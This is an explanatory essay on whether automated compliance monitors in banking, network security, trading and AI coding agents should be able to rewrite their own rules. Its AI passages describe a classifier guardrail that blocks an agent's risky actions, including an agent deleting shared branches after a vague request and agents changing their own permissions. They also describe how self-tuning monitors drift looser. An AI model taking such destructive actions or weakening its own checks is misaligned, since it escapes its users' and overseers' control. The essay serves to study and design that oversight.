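# Should automated compliance monitors be allowed to rewrite the rules they enforce?

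## What automated compliance monitors do

An automated compliance monitor is software that checks events against a set of rules, then records, flags or blocks any that seem to break them. Banks use monitors to check payments and cash deposits, brokers to check orders and trades, and companies of every kind to check traffic on their computer networks. More recently, developers have started using them to check AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Traditionally, people wrote the rules and the software applied them, but many monitors now adjust some of their own settings as data comes in, and a few write new rules. How much of this a firm should allow depends a good deal on what the monitor changes.

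A rule states what people may not do or must report. A control is the technical means of enforcing a rule, such as a filter, a limit or a hold. A threshold is the score or amount above which a monitor reacts. People in the trade often use "rule" for all three, so it is hard to know what someone means by a monitor that "updates its rules".

### One cash deposit, from the counter to the verdict

The Bank Secrecy Act, a US law of 1970, requires banks to report any cash transaction over $10,000 to the government, according to *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), a press release from Senator Kennedy's office on a bill to raise that threshold. Banks must also file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a set of transactions totalling $5,000 or more was designed to evade the Act. This is one of the cases listed in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory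 Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use. Splitting a large sum of cash into smaller deposits to stay under the $10,000 threshold is called structuring.

Suppose the owner of a small shop deposits $9,400 in cash, an amount that doesn't require a cash report. The bank's monitor receives a record of the deposit (amount, account, branch, time) along with the customer's earlier transactions, and computes a score. In the simplest systems, the score is the dollar amount or the customer's total over some number of days. In others, it is a statistical estimate of how much the deposit differs from the usual activity of this customer or similar customers. The monitor compares the score with a threshold. One typical filter that FFIEC describes picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another picks out series of smaller deposits, such as $3,000 each, that total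 $30,000 in 15 days. The $9,400 deposit falls in the first filter's range, so the monitor raises an alert, but the money still goes into the account.

Bankers call both figures thresholds, but the $7,000 is a monitor setting chosen by the bank, while the $10,000 is part of the government's rule. A bank can easily get its own figure wrong. The FFIEC gives the example of a structuring filter that fires only when a day's cash exceeds $10,000, which misses the people it is meant to catch because they stay slightly below that amount.

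An analyst then reviews the alert against what the bank knows about the customer, such as the line of business and any earlier alerts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists three possible verdicts on an anti-money-laundering (AML) alert: it has a harmless explanation, the account needs further watching, or the case needs a deeper investigation. If the shop owner's case is escalated, a designated person or committee decides whether to file a report. The bank normally has 30 calendar days to file, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious. The days are not counted from the software's alert, because an inheritance or a house sale can set off the same alert.

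Staff may then use a month of verdicts to reset the filters. In a monitor built on machine learning, the verdicts can serve as training examples, so that Tuesday's verdict changes the score of a similar deposit in the spring. A self-adjusting monitor relies on this feedback, which is one-sided because analysts give verdicts only on what the monitor flagged. If the shop owner had paid in $6,900, this filter would not have flagged the deposit, and no correction could have followed.

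The decision to file a suspicious activity report is also, according to FFIEC, "an inherently subjective judgment", and banks get little outside confirmation of it. In a letter summarized by the law firm Orrick (2026), two members of Congress put the volume for 2025 at about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. They cited a 2024 finding by the GAO, Congress's audit office, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of cash reports. A bank can't learn whether its filters work from a report that no investigator opens.

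Vendors sell this kind of software as regulatory technology, or RegTech. A broker's version monitors trades instead of deposits. It might score each share purchase by how soon a price-moving announcement followed, and pass high-scoring purchases to a reviewer.

### The same steps on a network and around an AI agent

An intrusion detection system watches a computer network, or one machine on it, for signs of a break-in or a violation of the organization's security policy. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), a handbook for US federal agencies, gives the example of an e-mail with the subject line "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe, both marks of a known piece of malware. The system alerts an administrator when a message matches that pattern. If the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, the pattern no longer matches, which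 is one reason operators have to keep changing what these systems look for.

An intrusion prevention system can do everything an intrusion detection system does and can also stop the event it detects. It may cut the connection, block the sender's address, or remove a harmful attachment and pass on the rest of the message. A single product often combines the two, and an administrator can turn prevention off.

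A guardrail is a monitor that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a guardrail called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case where a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

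The check has up to two passes. Before a risky action, a separate AI model called a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and quickly decides whether to allow the action, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and may then allow the action. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approvals. The bank's software, by contrast, doesn't block anything, and a person reviews its alerts.

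Anthropic no longer has a person approve ordinary actions because people had stopped reading the prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. The company also planted one dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time; auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might have taken more care in their own projects than in the mock environment, but the gap is very wide. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has launched a similar classifier for the same reason.

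### Right and wrong alerts

Every monitor makes mistakes of two kinds, which the cash filter can illustrate.

| | The monitor reacts | The monitor lets the event pass |
|---|---|---|
| The event breaks a rule | Correct alert: a launderer's split deposits reach an analyst | False negative: the launderer keeps each deposit under $7,000 and nobody looks |
| The event breaks no rule | False positive: an honest shop's takings reach an analyst | Correct pass: an honest shop's takings raise no alert |

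Precision is the share of alerts that are real breaches. If the filter produces 200 alerts in a month and 20 of them turn out to be structuring, its precision is 10%.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money for someone else. In a one-month live trial with three analysts handling the alerts, its precision was over 89%, compared with 61% for the existing rule-based system. This saves analysts a lot of time, but precision doesn't count the mules that neither system flagged. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of RegTech research, cites a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases.

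Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, as Scarfone and Mell point out. In Anthropic's early tests of auto mode, the quick first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second pass reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, of which about nine were missed.

A monitor with low error rates can still have poor precision when breaches are rare. Suppose that 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous and that the two-pass rates hold. The guardrail would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be correct. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about two in three of the same guardrail's blocks would be correct. A monitor that moves its own threshold whenever its precision falls is therefore responding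 partly to its own faults and partly to changes in how common breaches are.

### A ladder of powers

A firm can give a monitor more or less authority over the shop owner's deposit, and over the deposits that come after it.

1. Record. The monitor writes the $9,400 to a log and does nothing else.
2. Flag. It raises an alert for an analyst, and the deposit goes ahead.
3. Block. It refuses the cash, or holds the money, before anyone has reviewed the case.
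4. Adjust a threshold. Analysts have cleared nearly every alert between $7,000 and $8,000, so the monitor raises the bottom of its band to $8,000. Structuring is as reportable as it was before, but the monitor now looks for it in a narrower range.
5. Write or delete a rule. The monitor adds a house rule that no customer may pay in cash at more than three branches in a week, or strikes out the house rule that staff must refer large cash deposits by restaurants. Different conduct now counts as a breach.
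6. Change the goal for judging rules. The bank used to judge its rules by how much laundering they caught. The monitor starts judging them by how few alerts the analysts dismiss, and on that measure the best set of rules flags only the most blatant cases.

Recording, flagging and blocking each affect one deposit at a time, and a customer whose cash the bank refuses will probably complain. Changing a threshold, rule or goal affects every later deposit. If the change makes the monitor more lenient, it raises fewer alerts, which is much harder to notice than a complaint. This can lead to policy drift, a growing gap between the rule as enforced and the rule as intended. Higher steps on the ladder are not always more harmful, though, since a wrongful block can hurt a customer more than a small threshold change does. A monitor may also be able to adjust thresholds without having the power to block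 deposits.

### Who normally holds each power

In a bank, the monitor records and flags activity, but people officially control how it works. Management selects the thresholds. FFIEC advises that the bank's compliance officer or senior management should generally approve changes to a monitoring system, and that someone independent should validate its effectiveness. Examiners then check whether the filtering criteria are reasonable and whether the programming has been independently verified. The firm's leadership sets the goal. Under a rule proposed in April 2026 by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, the board, an equivalent body or senior management would have to approve the bank's whole written anti-money-laundering program, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The proposal also encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI.

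A bank can add its own rules, but neither the bank nor its monitor can change the legal duty to report large cash transactions. A bill that Senator Kennedy's office announced would raise the reporting threshold from $10,000 to $30,000. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is also considering higher thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known the customer.

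Some monitors have adjusted themselves for years. FFIEC describes "intelligent" systems that compare a customer's transactions with the customer's own history or with a peer group, and adapt as data accumulates. If the shop deposits a little more cash each month, $9,400 may gradually come to look normal without anyone approving a new figure. A check-cashing business should be withdrawing cash to pay its customers, but if one has always deposited large sums instead, a monitor that uses only the business's own history will treat the deposits as normal.

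*Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from NIST, the US standards agency, says that administrators of network monitors can usually set whether the system may block activity, and how, for each type of alert. Scarfone and Mell were already describing systems that change their own alert settings after detecting a threat, and others that reconfigure a firewall to shut an attacker out. Monitors with some power over their own thresholds, or over other controls, are therefore not new.

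Some guardrails already update themselves, but in auto mode the classifier can block actions while people share authority over its rules. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, which covers how to work out what a command really does and whether the user authorized it. Users can edit what counts as trusted, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. A company's administrators can add prohibitions that user requests can't override, or turn auto mode off. One of the default block rules covers attempts by the agent to change its own permission settings.

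The question is how far a monitor's own authority should extend, and whether the limit should be the same for a bank, a network and a coding agent.

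## When a monitor may block instead of only raising an alert

With its rules and thresholds unchanged, a monitor can either block a single suspicious event or flag it and let it go ahead. The better choice depends mostly on how likely the event is to be a breach, and on how much harm would come from blocking a legitimate event or allowing a breach.

### The condition for blocking

Let p be the probability that the event is a breach, F the cost of blocking a permitted event, and M the cost of missing a breach. A block is a mistake only if the event was permitted, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p)F. Letting the event pass is a mistake only if it was a breach, so the expected cost of that is pM. Blocking is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

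p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a wrongly blocked payment costs a bank $50 in staff time and lost goodwill, and a missed fraud costs $1,000. F/(F + M) is 50/1,050, or about 5%, so the bank should block a payment even if it is only 10% likely to be fraudulent. If the two costs are swapped, the bank should block only when it is more than 95% sure of fraud.

If a monitor blocks on every alert and makes ten wrong blocks for each correct one, blocking is worthwhile only when a miss does more than ten times as much harm as a wrong block.

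### Rare breaches

Suppose a monitor checks a million events, of which 100 are breaches. If it detects 99% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 permitted events, it raises 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. Its precision is 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%. There are 101 false alerts for each correct one, so blocking on every alert is justified only if a missed breach does more than about 101 times as much harm as a wrong block.

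People tend to overlook how much the rarity of breaches affects whether an alarm is likely to be real, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches both and wrongly reacts to one event in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two alarms in three are real. If it wrongly reacts to one event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms are real. Catching fewer intrusions makes much less difference. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. Making a monitor trustworthy enough to block therefore usually means reducing its false positives first.

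Poor precision also makes flagging less useful. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but he cites research on operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggests that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the dilemma that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies", under which the operator may delay before acting on a signal.

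Some monitors in use do far better than 1%. In the 2026 money-mule trial, about 39% of the old system's alerts were false, against less than 11% of the new one's. Blocking an account on every alert from the old system would have done more good than harm if missing a mule was more than about 0.64 times as harmful as a wrong block. For the new system, the threshold is about 0.12. Freezing an innocent person's account can do a lot of damage, so these ratios don't settle whether the bank should block.

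Claude Code's auto mode had lower precision in the earlier worked example, with about 40 wrong blocks for every 8 correct ones. At that rate, blocking is worthwhile if a dangerous action does more than five times as much harm as a wrong block. That is probably true of most of the actions it targets, because a wrong block usually makes the agent find another approach, while a dangerous command may destroy shared work.

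These calculations treat all of a monitor's alerts alike, but some are much more likely to be real breaches than others. Suppose that, among the 10,098 alerts above, the monitor gives its highest scores to a group of 60, of which 54 are real breaches. Precision in that group is 90%, so blocking is worthwhile if a miss does more than a ninth as much harm as a wrong block. Among the other 10,038 alerts, only 45 are real, and blocking is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 222 times as much harm as a wrong block. The monitor could then block the 60 and flag the rest. Someone would need to check the scores against outcomes, since a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a breach only if about 90% of events with that score turn out to be breaches.

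### Review, delay and reversibility

The formula compares blocking an event with letting it pass, and leaves out the possibility that a person steps in. Keep the bank's costs of $50 and $1,000, and suppose that a review costs $5 and always reaches the right verdict. The expected costs for one payment are:

| | Payment is 1% likely to be fraud | Payment is 20% likely to be fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Let it pass | $10 | $200 |
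| Block it | $49.50 | $40 |
| Flag it, and the review comes in time | $5 | $5 |
| Flag it, and the review comes too late | $15 | $205 |

A timely review costs the least in both columns, but a late one costs more than no review unless it helps the bank recover the money or catch the next fraud. So whether to block the 20% payment depends on whether a reviewer can check it before the money leaves.

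Often no reviewer can. If the million events above are one day's traffic and each alert takes ten minutes to review, the 10,098 alerts need about 210 people working eight hours each. A shorter queue doesn't always help. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority describes an incident in May 2018 at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, Citigroup's London broker. A client wanted the broker to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff split the purchase in two and got the first part, 2 million shares, into the closing auction, but they saw the alert about the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase moved the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The monitoring screen didn't rank alerts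 by size or urgency, which would have helped staff find the most important one.

The harm from a mistake also depends on whether anyone can undo it. A payment hold that an analyst lifts within the hour delays an honest customer by an hour, but a frozen account can leave a shop unable to pay its staff. If the monitor fails to block, a deleted database may be impossible to recover, whereas a suspicious cash deposit leaves a record that investigators can use weeks later. The case for automatic blocking is strongest when the harm is fast and permanent and the block is easy to lift. A short hold followed by human review is often best, because it gives the reviewer time and keeps F small.

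Attackers can also raise F on purpose. If a firewall blocks every address that sends suspicious traffic, an attacker can send traffic that appears to come from a customer's address and get that customer blocked.

### Detect mode before prevent mode

A firm usually doesn't know a monitor's false-positive rate on its own traffic until it has run the monitor there. To find out, it can use the learning or simulation mode that Scarfone and Mell describe in some intrusion prevention systems. In this mode, the system takes no preventive action but records when it would have. Administrators use that record to adjust the settings before they turn prevention on. Many people call running without prevention "detect mode" and running with it "prevent mode".

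The monitor runs on live traffic while staff check the blocks it would have made and count the mistakes for each type of alert. They then turn on blocking for the types with few enough mistakes and keep the others as alerts only. Alerts for known malware might qualify in a week, but those for "unusual" logins might never do so.

Before a monitor may block, its precision (the share of its blocks that are correct) must exceed F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a wrong block and M is the harm from a miss. If a wrong block does nine times as much harm as a miss, precision must exceed 90%. A firm can be 95% confident of that after a trial in which the monitor would have blocked 29 independent cases and been right every time. If a wrong block does 99 times as much harm, precision must exceed 99%, and the trial needs 299 such cases without an error. An alert type that fires twice a month would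 take more than twelve years to produce that many, so for rare events the firm has to rely on judgment or simulated attacks. When a miss does more harm than a wrong block, the required precision is much lower and the trial can be short.

Detect mode has drawbacks. Real attacks can succeed while the firm gathers evidence, and the record includes attacks the monitor missed only if they are discovered some other way. Results from a quiet month may also not hold in a busy one. A retailer that tests its payment filter in the spring could find it blocking thousands of honest customers during the December sales. And the results apply only to the version the firm tested, so a monitor that changes its own thresholds after the trial is to some extent untested.

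### Citigroup's trading error of May 2022

Trading firms commonly use two kinds of limit on the same orders. A hard block stops an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block shows a warning that the trader can dismiss, so in practice it only alerts the person who placed the order.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value, which created 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the total on the screen, but a data feed was down and the software had used −1 as the index price, so the total read −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

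At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks and 646 soft warnings. The soft limits included $50 million for a single order and $100 million for a whole basket, but the basket warning couldn't show the total because of the missing data. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them. A second pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

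| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by the typing error | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entry to the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped $255 billion before any selling began. The trading system split the rest into small pieces to sell over the day, and it had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order at 09:10. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

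The people watching the alerts didn't stop the trade. The team that normally monitored such orders was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader found the error alone after noticing a strange figure in a separate risk system.

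The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total, each after a 30% discount for settling. Both regulators pointed to the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013. By the time of the error it was set at $4 billion and would have cancelled the entire sale. London's hard limit of $2 billion applied to each order separately, and the average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion.

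Applying the blocking condition leads to the same conclusion the regulators reached. A basket worth more than $4 billion from this desk was very likely a mistake. Blocking it wrongly would have delayed the order while someone senior checked it, whereas letting a mistake through could move markets across Europe. There was little reason to rely on a dismissible warning. The warnings were accurate, but they failed because one click could dismiss 646 of them, much as Claude Code's users approved nearly every permission prompt they saw.

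Citigroup added the $4 billion basket block in London eleven days later and cut the limit on a single order to $250 million. It also corrected a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised the percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. The FCA concluded that the 5% setting would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

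### What the law requires before and after a trade

US law requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block some orders. *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, summarizes Rule 15c3-5, which the commission adopted in 2010. A broker's controls must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. These checks must be automatic unless people handle the order by hand throughout, for example by taking it over the telephone and writing it on a paper ticket.

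Under the rule, each broker chooses its own dollar amounts and should be able to explain them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists unreasonable thresholds among the failings that examiners find. For soft blocks, it recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. By contrast, Citigroup's London traders could release an order without reading the warning.

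In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) similarly requires firms that trade by algorithm to have automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages they send to an exchange. A firm can submit an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk management function has verified the order and a designated person has authorized it. If an algorithm repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must shut it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

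These requirements are current. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, draws on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which the law firm Linklaters says followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. The UK kept its own copy of the 2017 regulation after leaving the EU. In the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), the articles on pre-trade limits and market surveillance are still dated 1 January 2021, and only the article on firms' annual self-assessment is newer.

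By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016), which is still in force, requires surveillance systems for insider dealing and market manipulation to produce alerts for further analysis. It also requires "an appropriate level of human analysis" in deciding which trades could be abusive. Firms should not report every trade that sets off an alert, because they must assess each case for reasonable grounds for suspicion. For each trade they examine, they must keep a record for five years of why they did or didn't report it.

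The timing requirements differ as well. Under the European Commission's 2017 regulation, pre-trade limits apply before an order reaches the market, and alerts about disorderly trading must appear within five seconds. Alerts about possible manipulation can wait until the start of the next trading day, or until its end if part of the process is manual.

Enormous orders generally fit the condition for blocking. Software can read an order's size from the order itself, and an enormous one is probably a mistake that will do its damage within minutes. Insider dealing, however, depends on what the trader knew. Someone who buys shares the day before a takeover may have had a tip or may have been lucky, and the order doesn't show which. The probability of a breach is usually much lower, and an investigator can still act on a report that arrives days later. A block might even hinder the investigation,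 because the European Commission's 2016 regulation forbids firms to let suspects know about a report, and a refused order could strongly hint at one.

The same laws restrict who may change the limits. SEC staff interpret Rule 15c3-5 to mean that only the broker providing the access, not an affiliated firm that uses it, may adjust the financial controls during the day. The European Commission's 2017 regulation requires a person chosen by senior management to review any material change to a firm's live trading environment, including its risk controls, before it takes effect. FINRA criticizes firms that change a credit threshold during the day without approval or don't reverse a temporary change.

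## The difference between tuning a monitor and rewriting its rule

Many firms let technical staff adjust a monitor's settings but reserve changes to its rules for someone more senior. A firm could apply the same split to a monitor that edits itself, as long as people can tell the two kinds of change apart.

Tuning a monitor changes which events it flags, while rewriting its rule changes which events count as breaches. A false negative is a breach that the monitor misses, and a false positive is an event it flags that the rule does not forbid. Tuning succeeds if the flagged events match the breaches more closely, with the rule unchanged.

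On the ladder of powers, raising the lower limit of the structuring filter to $8,000 shrinks D, while adding the house rule about three branches a week enlarges R. Many other changes are harder to classify because the software contains only D. R depends on the wording of a law or policy and on how people apply it, so nobody can compare the two sets directly.

### Which settings fall on which side

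The 2007 handbook by Scarfone and Mell lists the main features that administrators can adjust in a network monitor. The examples below show that administrators can use each feature either to tune the monitor or to rewrite its rule.

| Feature | An edit that tunes the monitor | An edit that changes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Policy forbids password guessing, and the monitor now reacts to 10 failed logins a minute instead of 5 | Policy allows 5 gigabytes of downloads a day, and the monitor now reacts only above 10 |
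| List of forbidden items | Add a new address used by known malware | Add a file-sharing site that staff were free to use |
| List of allowed items | Exempt the firm's own security scanner from the alert for network scans | Exempt a director's laptop from every alert |
| Alert settings | Raise an alert's priority so that staff see it sooner | Switch off the only alert that enforces a prohibition |
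| Detection code | Recognize a malicious attachment after the attacker renames it | React only to successful break-ins, when policy also covers attempts |

When a threshold comes straight from policy, a firm that lets its monitor edit "thresholds but not rules" is letting it rewrite part of the firm's rules.

Alert settings are especially hard to classify as tuning or rewriting. In some products, switching off an alert also stops detection of the event, while in others the software still detects it but sends no message. Some products make such changes automatically. If an attacker sets off a flood of alerts, the system may stop alerting and temporarily ignore all further traffic from that attacker. This protects the system from overload but exempts the attacker from every rule during that time.

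Scarfone and Mell advise administrators to check regularly that each list entry is still accurate and necessary, and to treat edits to detection code like any other change to live software. Their advice is old, but NIST has not finalized a replacement. It published a draft revision in 2012 and has since retired the draft, according to a 2022 note on the web page for their handbook.

### How security teams reduce false positives

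In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) studied a commercial security operations centre, a team that watches other organizations' networks for signs of attack. Over 390 days, the detection rules they examined produced about 30 million alerts on two customers' networks, and the centre reported 42 incidents. A small minority of the rules caused most of the alerts.

The bluntest remedy for a noisy rule is suppression, or switching it off. A team can also limit repeat alerts to, say, one per sender per minute, or add an exception for a harmless program that keeps matching the rule. It can also narrow the signature, the pattern the rule looks for. For example, one rule reacted to any request for the administrator page of ColdFusion, a web program, even on servers that didn't run ColdFusion. A narrower version waits for the server's reply and raises an alert only if the server granted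 access.

An analyst at the centre rewrote some of its noisiest rules along these lines. In 27 days of live use, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the originals, a drop of 98%. On a public collection of recorded attacks, they still detected every type of successful attack that the originals had. But they raised no alerts about a failed attack for which the originals had raised 46.

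Whether this was tuning depends on the rule. The centre counts an event as an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded, so by its own standard it lost nothing. Scarfone and Mell's definition of an incident also includes an imminent threat of a violation. For a customer who wanted to hear about attempts, the change would have removed part of the rule, and the 98% figure would be the same.

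AI systems can now do some of this work. *RuleAutoPilot* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads recordings of malware's network traffic and writes detection rules for Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection program. The system then checks that each rule loads, fires on the malware recording, and doesn't fire on recordings of harmless programs. If a rule fails a check, a repair agent gets up to three attempts to fix it, using details of what went wrong. For example, when a rule fires on harmless traffic, the agent receives both the harmless and the malicious events that matched, so it can narrow the rule while still detecting the malware.

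The model wrote 2,530 rules, of which 83% passed every check the first time. The agent attempted 247 repairs, and 124 worked. Adding the check against harmless traffic cut the false-positive rate from 0.128% to 0.006%, while the rules' agreement with expert-written ones stayed about the same. But the harmless recordings came from programs run in a test environment, and a working office network would probably produce more unexpected traffic.

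The designers also had to decide what the repair agent could change. Some rules react to a rate, such as one computer opening at least 70 connections of a certain kind within a minute. If such a rule wasn't firing, deleting the rate condition would be an easy way to make it fire, but the designers did not allow this. They treated the threshold as part of the rule because the rate is what the rule exists to detect.

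### Four hard cases

Suppose a car wash sets off a bank's filter for structuring (splitting deposits to avoid reporting requirements) every month, and each time an analyst finds an honest explanation. The monitor responds by permanently exempting the car wash. This changes the rule as enforced, because the owner can now structure deposits without being flagged and nobody else can. On past data, the exemption still looks like excellent tuning, since it removes a false positive every month and misses nothing. An exception that covered only the car wash's usual amounts and expired after six months would be much closer to tuning.

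Permanent exceptions are common, at least in network security. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) analysed nine years of changes to a large public collection of rules for searching computer logs. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years after they were added. One rule watches for anyone deleting or disabling important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of an antivirus program kept setting it off, so a maintainer exempted every account that belongs to a machine rather than a person. That exemption covers far more than antivirus upgrades.

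The authors suggest that exceptions last because people review a rule when it fires, and an exception stops it from firing. Exceptions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only defence against a technique as on rules with backups. An attacker with no special privileges could qualify for about 64% of the exceptions based on file paths by choosing the right file name. The collection serves many organizations, so the figures may differ within a single firm, but exceptions at the car wash would escape review in the same way.

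In the second case, a bank raises a threshold because it has too few reviewers, regardless of whether the deposits are innocent. U.S. Bancorp did much the same when it capped its alerts to suit its staffing. This is still tuning in the strict sense, because a structurer whom the police find by other means has still broken the law. But if the monitor is the only way to find the conduct, people below the new threshold are in practice free to do it.

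A retrained model is harder to judge because nobody edits a setting or the text of a rule. Suppose overworked analysts have been clearing restaurants' deposits without much thought, and the bank retrains its model on their decisions. The new model scores restaurants as low risk. The written rule against structuring still applies to everyone, and the change log shows only a new version number.

The last case involves a guardrail that applies a written instruction, such as "do not delete shared work without the user's permission". The guardrail's language model might not treat "clean up old branches" as permission to delete branches on a shared server, but after an upgrade, the new model might. The agent may then do something that the guardrail used to forbid, even though the instruction is the same and possibly nobody at the firm using it made any decision. Changing the model alone can make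 a big difference. When Ur Rehman and colleagues replaced the language model in their system, its agreement with expert-written rules rose from 0.56 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was an improvement, but it also means that the two models' rules reacted to different events.

### A test by effect

In all four cases, an edit's effects are more informative than what was edited. To find them, a firm can keep a set of cases that people have already judged, run the old and new versions of the monitor on all of them, and list every case whose outcome changes.

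A change is tuning if it moves outcomes only toward the agreed verdicts. If an outcome moves away from its verdict, either the new version is wrong or the rule has changed, and someone with authority over the rule should decide which it is and whether to accept it. Some cases have no agreed verdict, like the failed attack attempts in Teuwen and Zambon's study. If a new version consistently treats a whole group of these cases differently, the change settles a question about the rule that people had left open.

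Suppose the $7,000 filter flagged 100 past deposits, of which analysts confirmed 20 as structuring and cleared 80. If the filter's lower limit is raised to $8,000, it flags 17 of the 20 and 50 of the 80. Precision rises from 20% to about 25%, so a monitor that evaluated its own changes by precision would score this one as an improvement. The test by effect identifies three structurers who would now get through. The bank may decide that missing them is worth 30 fewer false alerts, but that is a decision about how much structuring to tolerate.

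Small changes can add up to a rule change even if each one looks harmless. If a monitor raised the filter by $250 a month, each increase might cause it to miss one known structurer or none, but within eight months it would ignore everything below $9,000. The firm should therefore compare each new version with the last one a person approved, as well as with the one just before it.

Comparing the text of two versions of a rule is not enough to tell whether it now detects different things. In 31% of the narrowings that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found, the maintainer only added an item to an existing list, leaving the rule's structure the same. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), an earlier study of such rules, calls for tools that can distinguish a tidied-up rule from one that detects different things.

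Some systems already use a small version of the test. *GRIDAI* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents widen existing detection rules to cover new variants of an attack. The system stores one sample attack for each rule, and a widened rule must catch both the stored sample and the new variant. This stops the agents from dropping a rule's original target, but one sample can't represent everything the rule covers.

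Larger collections have gaps too. Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026), in *How It's Made*, ran workshops in which 60 people wrote more than 3,000 valid detection rules. Participants could see the results of only some tests, and they had trouble writing rules that worked beyond those tests. A monitor that tunes itself against a fixed set of cases could have the same problem, so it makes sense to hide some of the cases from it. The collection also needs invented cases. The car wash has never structured its deposits, so its permanent exception passes a test on past deposits but fails when someone adds an imaginary month in which the owner structures them.

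### Tightening and loosening

A firm might let its monitor tighten its settings freely but require approval to loosen them, because people complain about wrongful blocks but tend not to notice missing alerts.

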